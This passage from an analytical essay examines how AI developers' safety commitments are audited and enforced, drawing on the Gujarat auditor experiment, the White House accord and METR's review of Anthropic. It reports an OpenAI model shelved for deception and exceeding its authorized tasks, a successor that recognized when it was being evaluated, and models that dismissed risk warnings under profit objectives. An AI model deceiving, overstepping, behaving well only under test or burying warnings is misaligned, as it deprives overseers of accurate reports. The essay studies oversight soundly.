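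These scorecards are also proxy measures, with the usual faults. Stelling and colleagues graded what companies wrote rather than what they did. xAI released its model Grok 4 without the document that should have accompanied it, although the company had promised in its framework to share test results. In the White House study, the highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated sound and images, partly because companies that made neither passed automatically. The lowest was for protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy. Eleven companies scored zero on this, but some may have had good security without disclosing it.

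Even the arithmetic needs checking. Wang and colleagues give the average for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. If eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero and none of the other five scored above 66.7%, the average cannot be more than

5 × 66.7 ÷ 16 ≈ 20.8%,

so 17% must be the right figure.

Stelling and colleagues hope that public scores will push companies to improve. Law schools responded to public rankings partly by moving students with low test scores into programmes that the ranking did not count. An AI company could raise its framework score by changing "may" to "will", without hiring any more safety researchers. The firmer wording would still be useful because outsiders could cite it if the company broke its promise, but the company could also change it back. Anthropic's leading score was for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced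 in February 2026.

### Anthropic declares a threshold met

A better way to judge a threshold is to look at what a company does when it gets close. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which METR had read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private report implied a factor of 1.97.

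The public statement was accurate, but it gave readers little idea of how close the company was to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold.

METR also tried to estimate the speed-up for itself. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. These staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. METR mainly used an index that combines many benchmarks, and compared the index's growth since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 to October 2025.

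| Basis for the estimate | Speed of progress compared with before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A threshold of two falls well inside these ranges, so METR could not establish from the benchmarks alone whether Anthropic had passed it. The answer also depends on what should count. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, the speed-up from AI alone would be roughly

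1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7.

The baselines also differ. METR compared Anthropic's progress with the company's own rate in 2024 and 2025, while version 3.0 used the whole field's progress from 2018 to 2024, so "twice as fast" can mean different things under the two definitions. Benchmarks mostly test tasks with clear answers, and nobody knows how well these figures apply to messier research.

Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" because it could help other developers move faster. That is a sensible safety reason, since a company worried about rapid AI progress should not publish instructions for it, but a company that cared only about its lead over competitors would also want to redact this evidence.

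METR published both documents on 5 November 2026. Five days later, Anthropic declared in an amended registration statement for its share sale that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. By then the policy counted expected as well as observed acceleration, and Anthropic said it based the decision on what it expected "from future models and our overall rate of progress".

This was a cautious reading of uncertain evidence, and Anthropic gave it to investors nine days before its shares began trading. The company could have spent months arguing over the difference between 1.9 and 2. But METR had just published its own estimate, so staying silent would have been awkward. The declaration may also have added little to Anthropic's obligations, because if the required response was still the one in version 3.0, the company was committing to pursue goals it had already published.

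Anthropic had argued that companies will be more honest about thresholds if crossing one does not force them to stop. The November declaration is some evidence for that view. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold constrains what Anthropic does, because version 3.0 did not require the company to slow its research after crossing it. According to Lorica, METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year.

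### OpenAI shelves a model

On 28 September 2026, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Journal, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorized tasks.

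A finished model is expensive, and OpenAI's revenue in the following quarter was well below its own projections, so the decision to withhold the model is good evidence that a failed test can stop a release. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI put safety ahead of profit, because business customers have no use for an agent that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions. It would be harder to withhold a model that behaved perfectly for paying customers but could help someone build a weapon. The decision also seems to have rested on OpenAI's internal standards for alignment, not on a published capability threshold, so outsiders could not have predicted it or judged how badly the model had failed.

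The delay was short. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and said it scored about the same on most alignment tests as GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model. The new model took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, which suggests that the extra work achieved something. But in the system card, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI also reported more signs that the model recognized when it was being evaluated. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, its score can improve while its behaviour in ordinary use stays the same. This difference matters more when a developer relies heavily on such tests to decide what to release.

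### A fifth of the computing power

A promise about resources avoids some of these problems, because a company can count computing power without first deciding whether a model is dangerous. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than humans. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had "secured to date".

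Few safety promises from AI developers have been as specific, but OpenAI did not say how it would count the computing power it had promised. Suppose it had 100 units in July 2023. The team was then due 20 units, but OpenAI did not say whether that meant 20 every year, 5 a year for four years, or most of it at the end. The words "to date" also tied the promise to the computing power OpenAI had in 2023. If that total later grew tenfold, 20 units would be only 2% of it.

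In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year into its four-year project, though some of the research continued elsewhere in the company. Leike said publicly that the team had been struggling to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never come close to providing the promised 20%. OpenAI is one of the few parties that could show that it kept the promise, but it has never published figures that do so.

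Such a figure is still useful because it would show whether safety work keeps pace as a company grows. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making its models more capable. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic dropped that check partway through the assessment, before METR reached a conclusion.

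## Ways to write and check safety commitments

METR could not insist on checking how Anthropic divided its computing power, because it saw the company's data only with the company's agreement. An auditor paid by the company has another reason to yield to it, since the company can hire someone else next year. Other industries have had this problem for much longer, and researchers in India have tested a remedy.

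### Auditors whom the factory does not choose

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its pollution in three seasons and reported to the factory and the state regulator. Auditors needed a certificate, which they could lose for a false report, and could not audit one factory for more than three years in a row. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile mill cost around 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

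Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system together with the regulator. They randomly divided 473 factories into two groups of nearly equal size. One group kept the old system. For the other, they changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
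- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, accurate auditors earned more. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half received 52,500.

Near the end of the second year, engineers also re-checked some factories under the old system. Their readings of dust and soot from the boilers differed greatly from the auditors'. In the table, "just below" means between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

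| Dust and soot readings | Auditors | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system, above the limit | 7% | 59% |
| Old system, just below the limit | 73% | 19% |
| New system, just below the limit | 39% | 14% |

Auditors under the old system had apparently made up readings that would show compliance without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they wrongly reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system the share was about 5%, though the table shows some false reporting continued.

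Six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system, mainly because the dirtiest factories had cut their emissions. The fall is modest, but it is unusually good evidence about auditing because the researchers measured pollution as well as examining the audit reports. Some auditors worked under both systems in the same year and were more honest under the new one, so the reform did not depend on finding better auditors.

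Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package and could not separate their effects, though they think the bonus helped. The bonus probably wasn't enough by itself, because skipping the measurements saved an auditor about 26,000 rupees, while the most an auditor could lose in bonus was 17,500 rupees (52,500 − 35,000). Auditors presumably also feared losing their certificate or their place in the scheme. Factories had reason to fear the regulator, which had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. If the regulator had never acted, honest reports would probably have reduced pollution very little.

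This conflict of interest also exists outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite research by Strobl and Xia on two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same companies differed more when the agency paid by companies had more business to lose.

### The auditors in the White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page agreement with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Each company should have controls on its most advanced models, an internal team to check that the controls operate as intended, an external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls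 work, and an independent board committee to receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a board committee meeting, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

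Each company is choosing and paying its own auditor, as under Gujarat's old system, but with fewer safeguards.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | The factory | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The factory | A central pool | The company |
| Who may audit | Certified auditors | Certified auditors | Not defined |
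| Who receives the report | The factory and the regulator | The factory and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
| Who re-checks the work | Hardly anyone | Independent colleges | Nobody named |

In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) complains mainly about the missing definition. Two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality, because the accord doesn't specify who is qualified, what counts as independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. An evaluator might even assess controls that it had helped to design. Desai's firm sells such assessments and would gain from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these questions open. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would also protect careful auditors from cheaper, careless ones. In Gujarat, for example, an auditor who did 40,000 rupees' worth of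 work could hardly compete at a price of 24,000.

The signatories may still hire demanding auditors. Their business customers want reliable products, and METR has published conclusions that were surely unwelcome to Anthropic. But the accord does not require signatories to hire such auditors. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

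The six companies could copy the reform by paying into a common fund and letting an outside body assign the auditors. That body would need a public standard for the audits. The American government would be an awkward choice for this role because it has kept secret its framework for testing AI models. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called that decision "baffling" (Fortune, 2026).

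Re-checking would also be harder than in Gujarat. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two good evaluators can get different results from the same model because they ask it different things. If their pay depended on agreement, both would have reason to run the standard tests and skip the exploratory work that might reveal a new danger. The standard tests may already be out of date. Krywko points out in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

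Even under the new system in Gujarat, factories knew when the auditor was coming and could run their pollution-control equipment just for that day. A model that can detect tests creates much the same problem for AI auditors, and it is harder to arrange an unannounced test of a model than an unannounced visit to a factory.

### What the company measures and rewards

The dust readings suggest an easy way to check safety tests. If AI developers published every score on their threshold tests, instead of only whether the model had passed, outsiders could see whether scores piled up just below the thresholds. A single case, such as Anthropic's private estimate that AI had sped up its research by slightly less than its threshold of two, proves nothing, but fifty such results would be harder to explain. A pile-up can still be innocent, because a company might deliberately hold its models just short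 of a threshold, as a factory might clean up just enough to comply. Duflo and colleagues could rule this out only because they had the re-checks.

A company can also use several measures of safety. In Choi, Hecht and Tayler's first experiments, managers were less likely to mistake a measure for the aim when their pay depended on several. The measures need to be able to give conflicting results. Besides test scores, an AI developer could track the number of incidents in ordinary use and how long its staff took to stop a test after a warning. A count of incidents could expose a model that behaves well only during tests. But having more than a handful of measures can make matters worse. Etsy's 15 metrics let staff justify almost any project, and an AI developer with 15 safety metrics could probably find one that supported a launch.

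Involving staff in choosing the strategy may also help, but in Choi, Hecht and Tayler's 2013 follow-up, managers seemed to benefit only if they had made the choice themselves. Asking staff to comment on a draft safety framework may therefore achieve little. The people who run the tests would need a real say in which dangers to test for. This is hard to maintain in a fast-growing company, because most of its staff will have joined after someone else made the choice. Staff may also choose the aim that is easiest to score well on.

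One remedy, based on the multitask argument, is to reward the countable part of the job less. In the earlier charity example, cutting the weight on fundraising from 1 to 0.1 raised mission value from 3.54 to 4.98. An AI developer could stop tying bonuses to revenue and launch dates, and could keep the people who test a model separate from those who sell it. But if both groups own shares, both still gain when the model launches on time. To remove that incentive, the developer would have to pay its safety staff mostly in cash, which might make them harder to recruit.

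### Who can enforce a promise

An audit can reveal a broken promise, but someone then has to act on it. AI developers have made that difficult by leaving themselves a lot of discretion. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve companies with safety frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a dedicated risk officer was also zero. Banks and airlines have had both for decades, and adding them would cost AI developers little.

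The earlier cases suggest how far each possible enforcer can help.

| Enforcer | Power | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Can stop a release or replace the chief executive | Relies on managers for information and on staff who can leave |
| Trust | Can replace directors, and has no shares to protect | Anthropic's left a board seat empty for months |
| Attorney general | Can set conditions on a charity and enforce them | Had this leverage over OpenAI but not over Anthropic, which was never a charity |
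| Regulator | Can demand documents and impose fines | May have to judge a company by rules the company wrote |
| Court | Can order a company to pay or to change its conduct | Needs someone with the right to sue, who does so in time |

Stelling and colleagues report that under California's law on safety frameworks, a large developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though lawyers do not yet know what will count as a violation. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes. The law may also encourage vagueness, because a company that promises less has fewer promises to break. The EU's code of practice is better in this respect, because companies that sign it have to supply a framework that meets set criteria.

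Lévesque doubts that corporate structure makes much difference. Lévesque compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google, which belongs to an ordinary for-profit corporation, and concludes that they "all ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. This is because AI requires enormous amounts of capital. Anthropic, for example, had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

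The companies' need for capital is strong evidence that they are under financial pressure, but it doesn't show what they do when that pressure conflicts with the mission. "Any tension" is too strong, because Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms just before a share sale, and OpenAI accepted delays that its safety committee had requested. Those decisions may have cost the companies little in the end, so one can still claim that none of these structures has yet made a company give up a large part of its business. Lévesque is more cautious in another passage, calling it unclear whether the companies have the right incentives.

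The comparison is also limited because the three companies compete for the same chips, staff and customers. This might make them behave alike, even if their structures would matter in a less competitive market. A better test would compare how companies with different structures handled the same difficult decision, such as whether to stop an experiment after an early warning, but few such decisions are public.

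If capital is the main source of pressure, the most useful enforcers are those who do not depend on it, such as trustees without shares, attorneys general and regulators. A company's directors usually do depend on it, as do auditors who hope to be hired again.

### What reaches the board

Even an independent board can act only on what it hears. Someone has to decide which of many ambiguous reports are worth the directors' time, and companies increasingly give this work to AI. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested whether a company's commercial goals affect which reports the AI selects.

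So asked eight language models to review documents for a fictional consumer goods manufacturer. Each document contained a possible warning and a reassuring explanation from an in-house expert. In one, safety incidents had risen from one to two to four over three quarters, but the safety coordinator noted that the total was still below the level at which the company had to report them. Each model reviewed each document 50 times without any particular objective, and another 50 times with a short paragraph in its instructions that made maximizing profitability its "primary objective" and told it neither to escalate routine matters nor to miss serious risks.

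The models recommended telling the board in 74.4% of cases without the profit objective and in 60.5% with it. With the objective, they were also 6.8 percentage points more likely to accept the expert's reassurance. They acknowledged the risk in more than 99% of their written reasoning, but with the profit objective they more often used financial arguments to dismiss the risk.

A difference of 14 points can grow if reports pass through several hands. Suppose three reviewers in a row each decide whether to pass a report on, and each does so at the rate in the experiment. The share that reaches the board is then

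0.744³ ≈ 41% without the profit objective, and 0.605³ ≈ 22% with it.

The board would miss nearly half of the warnings it would otherwise see. This assumes that the reviewers decide independently, which colleagues rarely do.

The advice against escalating routine matters might have caused some of the effect, so a follow-up with four of the models omitted it and varied the objective.

| Objective | Change in the rate of dismissing the warning |
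|---|---|
| Maximize growth | +9.7 points |
| Maximize profit | +8.3 points |
| Profit plus safety | +6.4 points |
| "Stakeholder aligned" | +6.4 points |
| "Reasonable diligence" | +6.1 points |
| Safety only | +0.6 points |

In the middle rows, mentioning safety or stakeholders did not clearly help. That should worry anyone who relies on a duty to balance profit against other interests, which public benefit corporation law requires. However, those results fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. The figure for "reasonable diligence" also raises doubt about whether profit is the cause. Diligence is not obviously a way of making money, so perhaps almost any businesslike instruction makes these models more relaxed.

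The experiment has other limits. Three of the eight models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, barely changed their judgements, and developers have since released much more capable models. Because So chose warnings that a competent reviewer could reasonably either escalate or not, some of the reports that went to the board may not have deserved its attention. When a danger was obvious, every model escalated it whatever its instructions. But ambiguous warnings are common in safety work. For example, OpenAI's staff noticed suspicious activity a week before its agents crashed an internal server, and decided that the activity did not require stopping the tests.

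A company could give whoever sorts the warnings, human or AI, an instruction that mentions only safety. It could also have an auditor read a random fifth of the reports that never reached the board, as in the Gujarat re-checks. If the auditor often disagreed with the sorting, the directors would know they were missing reports they should have seen. Sending everything to the board would be simpler but probably worse, because part-time directors with a thousand reports would read very few of them. The accord's fourth layer also helps, since the board committee is supposed to hear from the internal team and the outside auditor separately.

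### One promise, rewritten

In 2023 AI companies told the White House that they "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams, advancing AI safety research" and several other things. Wang and colleagues turned this into yes-or-no questions, including whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, but someone still has to decide what "empowers" means. They recommend that a commitment specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it, and that companies publish that evidence, perhaps six months later.

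A version that an outsider could check might read as follows, with figures that are only illustrations:

> From January 2027, the company will give its safety research teams at least 15% of the computing power it uses for research and training each quarter. If it falls short, it will release no new frontier model until it has made up the difference. The head of safety may delay any release by up to 30 days, and only the board may overrule the delay. Within 45 days of the end of each quarter, an auditor will publish the total computing power, the safety teams' share, the method of counting, and every delay and overruling. An outside body will assign the auditor at random and pay the fee from a common fund. The company will publish any change to this promise 90 days before it takes effect, with the old and new wording side by side.

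If the company used 400 units of computing power in a quarter, it would owe the safety teams 60. If it gave them 50, it would have to provide the other 10, on top of the next quarter's share, before releasing a new model. Nobody outside OpenAI could do this calculation for its promise to the Superalignment team.

The rewritten promise leaves out much of the original. A team can have all its computing power and still have no influence, because nobody senior reads its results. The original promise also covered privacy and the protection of children, which would need their own clauses. The company might treat 15% as all that safety deserves, even in a year when the teams needed 30%. It could also count ordinary product work as safety research, much as one charity charged most of its finance director's time to programmes. The auditor could catch some of this, but would need to understand the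 research well enough to distinguish it from product work. Publishing the total would reveal to competitors how much computing power the company has. The auditor could publish only the percentage, but then outsiders could not check the calculation.

The company could keep the original sentence and put the new one beneath it. The auditor would check the number, and once a year the head of safety would write publicly, without needing the chief executive's approval, about whether the teams had the influence promised in the original sentence. This judgement would be subjective, but the head of safety would be well placed to make it.
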